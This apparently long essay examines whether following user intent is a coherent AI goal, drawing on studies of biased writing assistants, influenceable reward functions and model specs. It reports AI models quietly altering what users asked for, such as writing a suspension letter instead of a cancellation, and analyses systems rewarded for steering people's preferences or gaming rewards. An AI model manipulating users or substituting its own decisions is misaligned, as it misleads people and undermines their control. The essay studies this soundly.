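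Performance fell most when the user switched tasks. GPT 5.5 solved 87.5% of the math problems when the user only switched tasks twice, compared with 97% when the user only changed details twice. On database queries, a full reminder at every turn of what the user currently wanted raised its score after switches from 65% to 75%, but it scored 80% when given a single message, so keeping track of the request was only part of the difficulty. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better.

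These results about keeping up with a user are useful, but the user in this test always has a definite goal, first New York and then Brooklyn.

In another benchmark, Drift-Bench++, the system's own question can prompt the simulated user to change her mind without announcing it. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, found that asking questions helped only modestly in online shopping, where the success rate was 52.5% without asking and 58.0% with the best method. In retail customer service, the figures were 49.9% and 71.6%. The benchmark is closer to the manager's situation because a question can change what the user wants, but she can only switch to goals that the researchers mapped out beforehand.

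Zhang and colleagues also studied 16,596 real conversations with a commercial AI agent. Of the conversations on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between the request and what the user intended. The judges compared each request with an intention the platform had extracted from the conversation, so the figure doesn't show how often users had no settled intention to extract.

### Tentative wishes and firm ones

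People who design interactive tools seem to take unformed intentions more seriously than people who train models. Ram and colleagues surveyed 198 systems from research on human-computer interaction and classified each by the kind of gap its design presupposes. Systems built for users who don't know what they want usually generate possibilities for them to react to. StoryEnsemble offers a range of invented users, problems and solutions, and builds on whichever ones the designer using it picks. When users have left details open, systems tend to supply an editable default or display the open choices as settings. Sonora, which builds audio scenes, chooses the volume of a new sound itself. When users have settled details but not conveyed them, systems mostly propose a reading and ask users to confirm or correct it.

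These are sensible matches, but most of the systems stick to one approach even when the user's needs change. For example, a tool that only asks people to confirm its guesses will keep asking even when the user hasn't yet formed an intention to confirm.

Ram and colleagues also looked for systems that treat a tentative wish differently from a firm intention, and found almost none. The rest act on whatever the user says. Bratman's distinction between wanting and intending matters here because someone who is still deciding doesn't expect anyone to carry out everything she wants.

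Ram and colleagues based their survey on published descriptions of the systems, so they could classify only what designers assume about users, not what users had in mind. Two of them coded the same sample of 50 papers, but only one person coded each remaining paper. They also restricted the survey to open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, which excludes, for example, a tool that only tidies folders.

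A system can be very confident that someone is inclined to do something she has not yet committed to doing. If the manager remarks, "I suppose that old proposal could go," her assistant may be certain which file she means and fairly sure that she is leaning toward deleting it, but she has not told him to delete it. Ram and colleagues suggest that a system should respond to a likely but weakly held wish with a preview or a suggestion, and carry out only a firm one. The assistant could list the proposal among the files he is about to delete and let her remove it.

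## When an AI system helps form a request, whose intention is it?

Suppose the manager has never thought about the proposal. The assistant lists it among the files he is about to delete, and she reads the list and says "Fine." He seems to have guessed what she wanted, but she might also have said "Fine" if he had listed it among the files to keep.

| What he suggests | What she says | How his guess looks afterward |
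|---|---|---|
| Delete the proposal | "Fine" | Right |
| Keep the proposal | "Fine" | Right |

If he had tossed a coin to decide, she would have approved either result. But she has decided to keep the invoices, so she would have corrected him if the coin had come up "delete" for those. Her approval is evidence of an earlier wish only if she would have been less likely to give it without that wish. Here she would certainly say "Fine" to deletion whether she had wanted it all along or had no view until she saw the list, so nobody can tell from her answer which is true.

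The same circularity affects an AI system trained on users' approval. If a user would approve either of two suggestions, both earn the same reward, so the system can favor whichever one takes less work or suits the company that runs it. DiscoverLLM's simulated users can't reveal this problem, because the researchers fixed each simulated user's final requirements in advance.

### Writing with a biased assistant

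The best evidence that AI suggestions can change what people think comes from experiments on opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 and were not told that the researchers had instructed it to argue for one side.

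People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Some probably accepted suggestions to finish sooner, since the effect was larger among those who wrote quickly. But the effect also appeared among people who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

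The assistants also affected how participants answered a survey afterward. In the group that had used the favorable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. These effects are small, but few people noticed the cause. Only 10% of participants who agreed with their assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

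Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) reported two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardized testing, and those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect, so the arguments themselves probably explain only part of the change.

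In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's views weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their views moved toward the assistant's position, while the control group's views did not change. Dolan adds that in the first experiment the shift occurred even among the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions. Williams-Ceci's own statement is that attitudes shifted "even including" such people, which may mean only that the average still moved when the researchers counted them.

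Williams-Ceci suggests several possible explanations. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, or infer their views from it. The assistant's side may also come to mind more easily. If either of the first two explanations is right, a writer's later agreement with her essay results partly from having written it, so it is poor evidence that the assistant expressed what she already thought.

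People don't always adopt an AI's position. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated claims before and after reading an AI's answer. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed their beliefs most, but a surprising number of people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it.

### Mistaking a suggestion for one's own idea

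In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this influence works by reanalyzing 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment and interviewing 19 new people who had just written with a biased assistant. In the earlier sessions, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, apparently because they spent so much time reading suggestions. Topics from the assistant's suggestions also became more common in their essays.

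Bhat and colleagues think suggestions lead writers to ask themselves "Do I agree with this suggestion?" instead of "What do I think about this?" One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The circularity in the manager's case arises here too. Most people could sincerely agree both that social media connects friends and that it spreads misinformation. An assistant that offers only one of these points can shift an essay toward that point, even if the writer never accepts a sentence she thinks is false.

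The writers generally felt in control. One admitted drifting from a neutral position but was comfortable with that because they could always have taken the text back. Another denied being influenced, pointing out that they had rejected some suggestions. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three studies of biased writing assistants, says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that writing this way feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid".

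This is good evidence that people underestimate how much an assistant influences them, but weaker evidence that they mistake its ideas for their own. Some interviewees knew where an idea had come from, including one who said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the suggestions. But the interviews came right after the writing, and participants watched a replay that highlighted the text they had accepted. A better test would show people their essays a month later, without the highlighting, and ask which ideas had been theirs.

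Something similar could happen with plans. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, imagine a newcomer to Cambridge who asks an AI system where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket store, and the newcomer keeps shopping there. Without the suggestion, the newcomer might have chosen ALDI, which is cheaper. Their test is whether the system's answer helped cause the belief, which it can do even if the person feels entirely independent. After a few months, the newcomer may sincerely say "I've always liked Waitrose", and a system that learned from those shopping trips would rate its first suggestion as a good one.

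### Which preferences should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out the problem mathematically. Most methods for training AI systems assume that a person has one fixed reward function. The paper instead lets it depend on her *cognitive state*, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state.

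Let *R*(θ, *a*) be the score that she gives to an action *a* when she is in state θ. Over *n* steps she passes through states θ₀, θ₁ and so on up to θₙ, while the system takes actions *a*₀ to *aₙ₋₁*. To add up how well it did, we have to decide which of her states should do the scoring:

- Initial preferences: the sum of *R*(θ₀, *aₜ*)
- Current preferences: the sum of *R*(θₜ, *aₜ*)
- Final preferences: the sum of *R*(θₙ, *aₜ*)

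In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now scores this at −100, but once he believes the theories he scores it at 100. Suppose also that a day on which the system does nothing is worth 10 points to Bob as he is now and 0 to Bob the conspiracy theorist. Over three days, the totals are:

| Whose scores count | Show him conspiracy theories every day | Do nothing | What the system should do |
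|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Bob | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Do nothing |
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Convert him |
| Final Bob | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Convert him |

If Bob's current preferences count, converting him scores higher than doing nothing only if the system has enough time. Over two days, converting him earns 0 points and doing nothing earns 20. If his final preferences count, converting him scores higher even over a single day, because the converted Bob's preferences are also used to score the act of converting him.

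Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods resemble the objectives that reward influence. Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time use something like current preferences. Training a chatbot on people's ratings resembles using final preferences, because people usually judge a reply after reading it. A reply can then earn a higher rating by flattering the reader or hiding a mistake.

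Serving people's initial preferences can trap them, though it looks safer. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the start, a system that serves his initial preferences should keep him one, and even draw him back if he loses interest. Such a system can also change people. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. The system will encourage him to become one and then keep him at it, however unhappy he is.

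All these people start out with definite preferences, but the manager has none about the proposal. Suppose she scores keeping it and deleting it at 0 each before anyone asks, and would give 10 to whichever one she approved. Then neither her initial preferences nor the final ones she would form favor either option. But if her assistant could present deletion so attractively that she would give it 15, then under the final-preference standard he should do so, even though nothing about her beforehand made deletion the better choice.

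Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. The most cautious one allows a system to act only if every version of the person it could bring about would be at least as happy with the result as with the result of doing nothing. This rule permits some influence, such as good teaching, but it would require Bob's system to do nothing. It would also stop the assistant from deleting the proposal, since the manager might have come to want it. The rule protects people well, but Carroll and colleagues accept that it would make many systems useless.

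### Holding users to what they said before

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may give too much weight to what the user wanted before. Yang tested six models for this in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026). In one scenario, each model spent ten turns discussing an employee called Alex with a simulated executive who had removed him. The executive then asked for a message that went against the position they had developed, such as a letter offering Alex his job back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the message in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times.

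Some models wrote the message but changed it. Across the six models, 71 of the 197 messages contained something that nobody had asked for, most often an apology or conciliatory language. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies included that email. In 45, the model withheld the email, and in the other 36, it wrote that the company was merely pausing or delaying its plan to go public.

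A human adviser might also question such a sudden reversal, especially since the executive gave no reason for it. But announcing a different decision in the founder's name is much harder to defend.

Yang then tested how people respond. In an imagined investment, 360 people wrote to other investors in support of a startup, learned that its main backer was pulling out, and chose to withdraw all their own money. They signed a statement explaining why and asked an AI assistant for a letter canceling the investment. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies. The table shows four of the six conditions.

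| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing | Later said they wanted to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the person's own earlier reason for investing | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Asked whether they wanted to hear its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% | 57.4% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment, without pointing out the change | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% | 70.0% |

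People who received the wrong letter were no more likely than those who received the right one to say that the assistant had questioned their decision. Of the 45 who sent the wrong letter, 34 said afterward that they wanted to suspend the investment. A developer who looked only at their final answers would count all 34 as successes, even though they had asked for a cancellation.

The wrong letter can't explain all 34 answers, because 43.3% of people who received the right letter also came to prefer suspension. Yang also asked about their intentions only after they had acted, so some may have noticed the change and liked it. But 11 people sent the suspension letter and still said they wanted to cancel. The participants had no real money at stake, and people may be more careful with their own investments. They also could only request changes to the letter, not edit it themselves.

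### When is it wrong to influence an intention?

If a waiter recommends the soup and you order it, you intend to have soup, even though the idea was the waiter's. In the same way, once the manager decides to delete the proposal, the intention is hers. It doesn't follow that she had it before her assistant spoke, or that he was right to lead her to it.

Nobody can help another person think without influencing her. People use conversation to work out what a remark will count as, and good teachers, therapists and architects deliberately change what their students and clients want. Someone who can't yet say what is wrong with her essay may need suggestions more than she needs to be left alone. An assistant that refused to make suggestions would also influence her, since people with no alternatives in front of them often repeat what they did last time.

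One reason for more caution with AI is scale. A waiter's taste affects one restaurant, but millions of people may receive suggestions from the same model. Naaman points out in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could change the result of an election. A customer can also guess why a waiter is praising the soup, whereas a model can be biased without its users, or even its developers, knowing.

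In *Intention Is All You Need*, Sarkar (2024) argues that generative AI "supplies intention" instead of just carrying it out. Sarkar cites a study of 758 consultants in which most of those using ChatGPT kept around 90% of what it wrote, and their ideas varied less than those of consultants working without it. The AI's influence on each piece of work may be barely noticeable, but together these influences push people toward similar results, which Sarkar calls *mechanised convergence*. The study is strong evidence that AI makes people's work more alike, but weaker evidence about their intentions, since a consultant who keeps 90% of a draft may have only wanted an adequate memo.

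Sarkar also argues that people often form intentions by meeting resistance, as a sculptor does with stone, and suggests that AI should sometimes act as a critic or provocateur. This would suit someone who is still working out what she wants. But once she has decided, a challenge can keep her from sending her request. In Yang's results, many people whose assistant challenged them sent nothing.

Researchers and philosophers have several ways to tell acceptable from unacceptable influence. The most obvious is *transparency*, or telling people that a system may be steering them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote and told others afterward, but "nothing helped", Naaman told Scientific American. A general warning may be too vague to act on. Yang recommends that a system point out any important departure from a request, separately from the document, and get the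 user's explicit approval. Yang didn't test this, but it seems more promising because a statement like "This letter suspends the investment instead of canceling it" gives the user something specific to reject.

We could ask instead whether the person would endorse the influence on reflection, knowing how it had worked. This test rules out tricks that people would resent if they found out, but not what happened to Bob, who would be grateful for his conversion. It also can't show that the assistant suggested the right thing to the manager, because she would probably be just as content on reflection if he had suggested the opposite.

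*Reversibility* limits the damage when the other tests fail. If the assistant moves the proposal to an archive, she can get it back after lunch with her old colleague. But people undo a change only if they come to object to it, and the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed seem to have accepted suggestions more readily because they knew they could change them later.

Offering a range of options deals with the circularity more directly. If the assistant asks "Keep it or delete it?", the manager has to reject one option, so we learn more from her answer than from "Fine". The order of the options may still sway her, and in more complex cases someone has to choose which options to offer. Participants in the 2023 experiment could ask for another suggestion at any time, but it came from the same biased model.

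A record of who contributed what would at least stop people from treating a suggestion as evidence of an earlier wish. Bhat and colleagues' replay was a little like such a record. After watching it, the participant who had planned to write about benefits recognized that the suggestions had been about fake news, mental health and harassment. The record would also have to include rejected suggestions, because some writers argued against what the assistant proposed, writing every word themselves on a topic that came from the assistant. Naaman writes down some thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the first idea was his.

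The manager's assistant could keep such a record in one line: "I suggested deleting the proposal, and she agreed." When he next finds an abandoned draft, he will know from it that she has never told him, unprompted, that she wants such drafts deleted.

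## Is doing what the user intends still a well-defined goal for AI?

According to the assistant's record, the manager had no intention about the proposal until the assistant suggested deleting it. An AI system in the assistant's position has a problem if its only purpose is to do what its user intends.

In 2018, Paul Christiano defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its user wants. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its success. An assistant who deletes the invoices because he believes the manager wants them gone is aligned with her in this sense, even though he has made a mistake. Knowing her better would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned. Christiano also left out the question of what is right or good. He thought "what the person wants" would be even harder to make precise than "trying".

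Other people use "intent alignment" more broadly or more narrowly. The broadest use covers any system that tries to do what people would want, including one that acts on its own good values and takes no orders. The narrowest covers only a system that follows particular people's instructions as those people meant them.

### Six things a system could aim at

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets. The last column of the table applies them to the proposal.

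| Target | What the system does | What happens to the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It goes if it counts as an old file |
| Expressed intentions | What I intend it to do | No answer, because she intended nothing about it |
| Revealed preferences | What my behavior shows I prefer | Unclear, because she hates clutter but once rescued a similar draft |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | It depends on what the file says, and perhaps on how she learns it |
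| Interests | What is best for me | It stays if she will need it |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as I or my society see it | The colleague who wrote it may have a claim too |

Gabriel objected to bare instructions because a system can follow them too literally. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a system trained to get a high score went around in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Aiming at what the user intends avoids this. But Gabriel recognized that a very fast system would sometimes have to act without "well-formed intentions from a human operator", and cited Bratman's idea of partial plans to explain why intentions can give incomplete guidance.

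Gabriel proposes aiming at values, but the targets further down the table are not fully well defined either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior reveals little about preferences, and a person's informed preferences depend on how she gets her information. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to put into practice. It suggests treating values as the criteria people use when they choose, excluding those that only serve some further purpose. The manager has at least two such criteria, tidiness and loyalty to a friend, and they lead to different decisions about the proposal.

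### From a missing intention to an undefined goal

The case against intent alignment can be set out in six steps:

1. A system is intent-aligned only if it is trying to do what its user intends.
2. On many points that a task forces the system to decide, the user intends nothing.
3. Where the user intends nothing, no choice counts as trying to do what the user intends.
4. So on many points, intent alignment doesn't tell the system what to do.
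5. A goal that leaves many points open in this way isn't well defined.
6. So intent alignment isn't a well-defined goal.

Step 1 is a little narrower than Christiano's definition, which was about what the person *wants*. People want many things they don't intend, so his definition covers more cases. But the manager didn't want anything in particular done with the proposal either.

Step 2 is true, though nobody knows how many of these points matter to users. Many are like the order of deletion, where any choice will do. For the rest, researchers have rarely checked whether users had no intention or just didn't express it. Quine and Kripke's skeptic would extend step 2 to every point in every task, but that wouldn't explain why only the proposal is a problem.

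Step 3 is more doubtful. The manager had no wish about the proposal, but she probably has a standing wish about how her assistant works, for example that he check before destroying anything she might miss. If so, asking her would be doing what she wants, even though neither deleting nor keeping the file would be.

One might also object that people can try to do the impossible. A prospector can look for gold in a hill that has none, but not after learning that it's empty. Likewise, a system can try to carry out a decision its user hasn't made if it wrongly thinks she has made one, and by Christiano's definition that system is aligned. But a system that understands its user well enough to see that she hasn't decided can't try to follow her decision, so the objection applies only to systems that misunderstand their users.

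Step 5 is false as it stands. Bratman's plan to fly home on Sunday left open which cab to take, but it was still a good plan. The manager's intent is also incomplete, but it still rules out deleting the invoices. Showing that an incomplete goal is a bad one would require two more premises: that the gaps fall where the choice matters, and that the system can't leave them open. Both are sometimes true, as with the proposal on Friday. In those cases something other than the user's intent will determine what the system does, and its developers should know what that is.

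### Too little or too much

Another argument against intent alignment is that even ordinary instructions require a lot of judgment. Nearly every instruction is ambiguous somewhere, so the system has to resolve the ambiguity or ask. Instructions can conflict, as when someone wants a short summary that leaves out nothing important. And if a user asks for something that would be terrible by her own standards, a good system shouldn't just do it. To handle these cases, the system has to work out how she would settle trade-offs she has never thought about. If it does this thoroughly enough, it is pursuing her idealized values, much like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. If it stops short, it will eventually do something she wouldn't want. Critics conclude that, either way, "following her intent" doesn't describe a stable goal.

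Defenders of this goal can limit it to cases where the user has an intention. People have few intentions about the distant future, so a system that is supposed to follow their long-term intent has very little to follow. But people do mean something by the instructions they give today, and a system can coherently try to do what they meant.

This reply works for "Delete the file called budget-2019", but other short-term instructions raise some of the same difficulties. Suppose a disgruntled employee gets into the manager's account and tells the assistant to delete everything. The assistant has to decide whether this counts as an instruction from the manager, who has never explained how to decide. A system that handled such cases well would need to understand a lot about people and organizations, and critics doubt that we could still describe it as merely following instructions.

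The critics are right that there is no sharp line, but they make too much of it. Human assistants work somewhere between obeying every word and running their employer's life, and nobody thinks their job is incoherent. The lack of a line would matter much more if small errors about what a person wants became disasters in a very powerful system. That may happen, but the vagueness of "intent" doesn't show that it will. It depends on how powerful systems behave and on whether people can still stop and correct them.

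### Choosing between readings that nobody chose

Engineers often deal with an unclear request by giving each reading a probability. This makes sense for the invoices because there is a fact about whether the manager wants to keep them. If the assistant is 70% sure that the manager does, more evidence should move the assistant toward the right answer.

Assigning probabilities makes less sense for the proposal. She meant neither that he should delete it nor that he should keep it, so each reading should have a probability of zero, and an assistant who gives them 70% and 30% is wrong about both. He can reasonably be 70% sure that she would *say* "Delete it" if he asked in a certain way, but that is only a prediction of her answer.

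He could keep the numbers and call them weights, which measure how well each reading fits her words. But there is no true answer for the weights to converge on, so somebody has to choose them, and that choice can determine what happens to the file.

Suppose "old" has a third reading, "replaced by a newer version", which is what people usually mean when they say "delete the old version". The proposal is four years old, someone opened it last week, and nobody has written a newer version. The invented scores below show, out of 10, how well each action would satisfy each reading.

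| What the assistant does | "Created years ago" | "Unopened for months" | "Replaced by a newer version" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the proposal | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Leaves it in the folder | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Moves it to an archive | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Asks her, then does what she says | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

Suppose first that he can't reach her, so asking isn't possible. If he wants the highest expected score, everything depends on *p*, the weight he gives to "created years ago":

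- Deleting scores 10*p*.
- Leaving it scores 10(1 − *p*).
- Archiving scores 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*), which is 5 + 3*p*.

Leaving the file is best if *p* is below 5/13 (about 38%), deleting it is best if *p* is above 5/7 (about 71%), and archiving it is best in between. With three equally weighted readings, *p* is 1/3, so he leaves the file. But one of those readings, "created years ago", is imprecise. If he replaces it with "more than one year ago", "more than two" and "more than three", he has five readings, three of which cover the proposal. With equal weights, *p* is now 3/5, so he archives the file. Splitting one reading into three has changed his choice, even though nothing about the manager has changed.

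If he can reach her, asking has the highest average, even with one point off for the interruption. But giving it a nine under each reading assumes that her answer would reveal which one she had in mind, and she had neither in mind. The reason to ask is that the decision is hers. That reason still holds when the assistant is very confident, but the scores can then favor acting without asking. If he gives "created years ago" a weight of 95%, deleting scores 9.5 and asking scores 9, so he won't ask, although she still hasn't decided anything.

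A more cautious rule is to act only in ways that satisfy every reading. Tim could do this by putting all the beer in the bucket, but the assistant can't come close except by asking. The rule would also make the assistant stop work to ask about details the manager doesn't care about, such as whether to delete alphabetically or oldest first, because no order is both.

The most permissive rule accepts any action that satisfies at least one reading. This gets the order of deletion right. But it also lets him delete the proposal, and an AI system could use it to pick whichever reading takes the least work.

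None of these rules is right for every gap, because the list of readings doesn't show how much the manager would care about the difference between them. The assistant can often make a good guess, because he knows that people rarely mind what order files disappear in but often mind losing the only copy of forty pages of work. So he can pick any order, and ask about the proposal or at least put it where she can get it back. This is sensible, but he can also misjudge what would matter to her.

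### Repairing the target

The simplest way to keep the goal well defined is to have the system aim only at intentions the user has formed. There is then always a fact about whether it succeeded. But suppose a manager wants a folder cleared by Friday and hasn't decided what to do with a proposal in it. Leaving the proposal there is also a choice, so the assistant needs some other guide for everything she hasn't decided.

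We could instead define the target as the set of outcomes her intent doesn't rule out. This works for details she has left open. But it also treats the proposal as one of those details, so a system that always deleted such files would meet the target every time.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a more general version of this problem. People's preferences are often incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor are indifferent between them. A system that ranks every outcome may reliably push people toward one option before they have formed a preference.

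The paper shows how this could happen even if the system's goal changes with each instruction. Let *R*(*s*, *c*) be the reward the system gets in situation *s* under instruction *c*. If it tries to maximize its total reward over time, Σ*R*(*sₜ*, *cₜ*), it has a reason to prefer instructions that are easy to satisfy. Suppose it would earn 10 points for carrying out "Delete the proposal" and 6 for carrying out "Keep it and tidy it up". It would then earn more by persuading the manager to choose deletion.

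Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the system should compare two outcomes only if the user gives the same instructions at the same times in both. It would prefer doing a task well to doing it badly, but have no preference between a future where she asks for deletion and one where she asks for tidying. This is an attractive way to stay neutral while she makes up her mind. However, they admit that it isn't clear how to build such a system at scale, and the proposal doesn't settle what the system should do with the file before she decides.

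Another possible goal is for the system to settle the point with the user fairly, for example by telling her what is in the file, presenting both options evenly, and letting her change her mind later. Fairness would be the hard part, since AI systems can easily shape what users come to want.

This approach also seems to lead to a regress, but the assistant can stop asking questions as soon as every remaining reading of the manager's answer calls for the same action. Suppose he asks whether to delete unfinished work, and she says, "Only if nobody needs it." He has to ask whether she means anyone who needs it today or anyone who might need it someday. Her answer will be in words too, so it may need another question, and he would never finish if he had to continue until nothing was unclear. But if he asks, "Shall I delete this file?" and she says, "No," he can leave the file alone without settling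 exactly what she means by "delete".

Deciding whether to ask at all leads to a regress that is harder to stop. Christiano thought an aligned system should make this decision too by trying to do what its user wants. It would consider how much the matter means to her, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying a question would be. But the manager may have no settled view about how often she wants to be interrupted, and asking her would be another interruption. At some point the system needs a default that doesn't come from her.

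Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look for that default in the role of an assistant. They propose that general-purpose AI systems should follow an ideal of what a good assistant does, instead of matching one person's preferences. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user prefers. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision without taking a position on which option is best. It also respects the values of the user and of other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train systems this way to some extent, because the people who rate a model's replies usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether they want it for themselves.

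This is the most useful of the repairs, because it gives the assistant some guidance about the proposal. Whatever the manager did or didn't mean, a good assistant wouldn't destroy a colleague's work on a guess. But the repair doesn't replace her intent, because the assistant still has to find out that she wants the invoices kept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system would have to learn each user's preferences separately. They also think society should decide collectively what a good assistant is, whereas at present AI companies write most of the rules for their own systems.

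### What the companies' documents assume

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The new version is built around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. In March, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* had listed three goals at the start of the document: deploying models that empower people, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company's license to operate. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

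Parts of the new approach seem to assume there is always an intent to find. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, "while remaining faithful to human intent". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend. A model could use old conversations to learn what the manager wants done with the invoices, but it could use them only to predict a decision about the proposal.

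Mowshowitz quotes a more careful passage from OpenAI, which warns against a model that follows instructions only literally and against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made". The assistant needs this distinction between a prediction and a decision. If he follows it, he can't delete the proposal just because he is 95% sure what she would say.

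Under the Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it, the model should also cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can, and seek clarification when needed. This is the cautious rule from the table, with clarification as the fallback when no action satisfies every reading. Mowshowitz complains, however, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, adds that the document describes how models should behave, and that OpenAI admits its models don't fully do so yet.

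Anthropic relies less on intent. Its *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behavior it wants its model Claude to have. TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness* reports that Claude considers a user's "immediate desires" among other principles. This approach is closer to values than to expressed intentions on Gabriel's list. Mowshowitz similarly contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action.

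One participant in the forum discussion *Claude's new constitution* calls Anthropic's plan "wildly optimistic about ambitious value learning". The participant objects that if a system has complicated goals of its own, people can't treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning sign. This is a strong reason to want obedience when the user's instruction is clear. It is a weaker reason in the case of the proposal, because the system isn't disobeying anyone whether it deletes the proposal or keeps it.

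### Principles leave gaps too

If a company's principles take over where the user's intentions stop, they need to settle what the user hasn't, but they often don't. In August 2025, OpenAI used a model to rank replies by how well they followed its Model Spec, and afterward described the Spec as "inherently underspecified". For example, the Spec says that the model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and OpenAI acknowledged that different readings of that sentence could produce different rankings.

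*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) also argues, more generally, that a principle such as "be helpful" can be clear and still not determine what it requires in a particular case. The argument draws on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. Its evidence comes from Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2025), who looked at data in which people or models choose the better of two replies. In a large share of cases, the relevant principles conflict or none of them decides the matter, so the labeler has to use their own judgment, and the finished label doesn't show that they did.

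An unclear request leaves the model with a similar choice. It can ask a question, give a tentative answer, refuse, or offer something more limited. "Be helpful" and "avoid harm" don't say which, so the model's habits decide. Razeghi points out that developers can miss these habits if they test a model only by having it judge replies that someone else has written. Let *P* be the distribution of requests and replies when the model writes its own, and *Q* the distribution in the test. If the harm of a reply runs from 0 to *L*, then:

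|average harm in use − average harm in the test| ≤ 2*L* · TV(*P*, *Q*)

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. The factor of 2 isn't needed when harm can't be negative. Suppose the model asks a clarifying question 40% of the time, but the test contains no clarifying questions, and the other replies have the same distribution in both. TV is then 0.4, so the failure rate in the test could be off by as much as 40 percentage points.

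Razeghi is right that principles need interpretation when they conflict or don't settle a case. But they don't need it every time, for the reason Wittgenstein gave about signposts. Most people who read "Delete the file called budget-2019" just delete the file. Buyl and colleagues did find that labelers sometimes disagree even when the principles agree, but Razeghi treats these cases as misreadings, which implies that the principles had a correct reading.

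Unlike the manager, an AI company can decide in advance. OpenAI or Anthropic could publish a rule that their models should archive other people's unfinished work and never delete it without asking. An AI in the assistant's place would then know what to do with the proposal, although the rule would be no evidence of what the manager meant. The AI would also have to judge whether forty pages of analysis without a conclusion count as unfinished.
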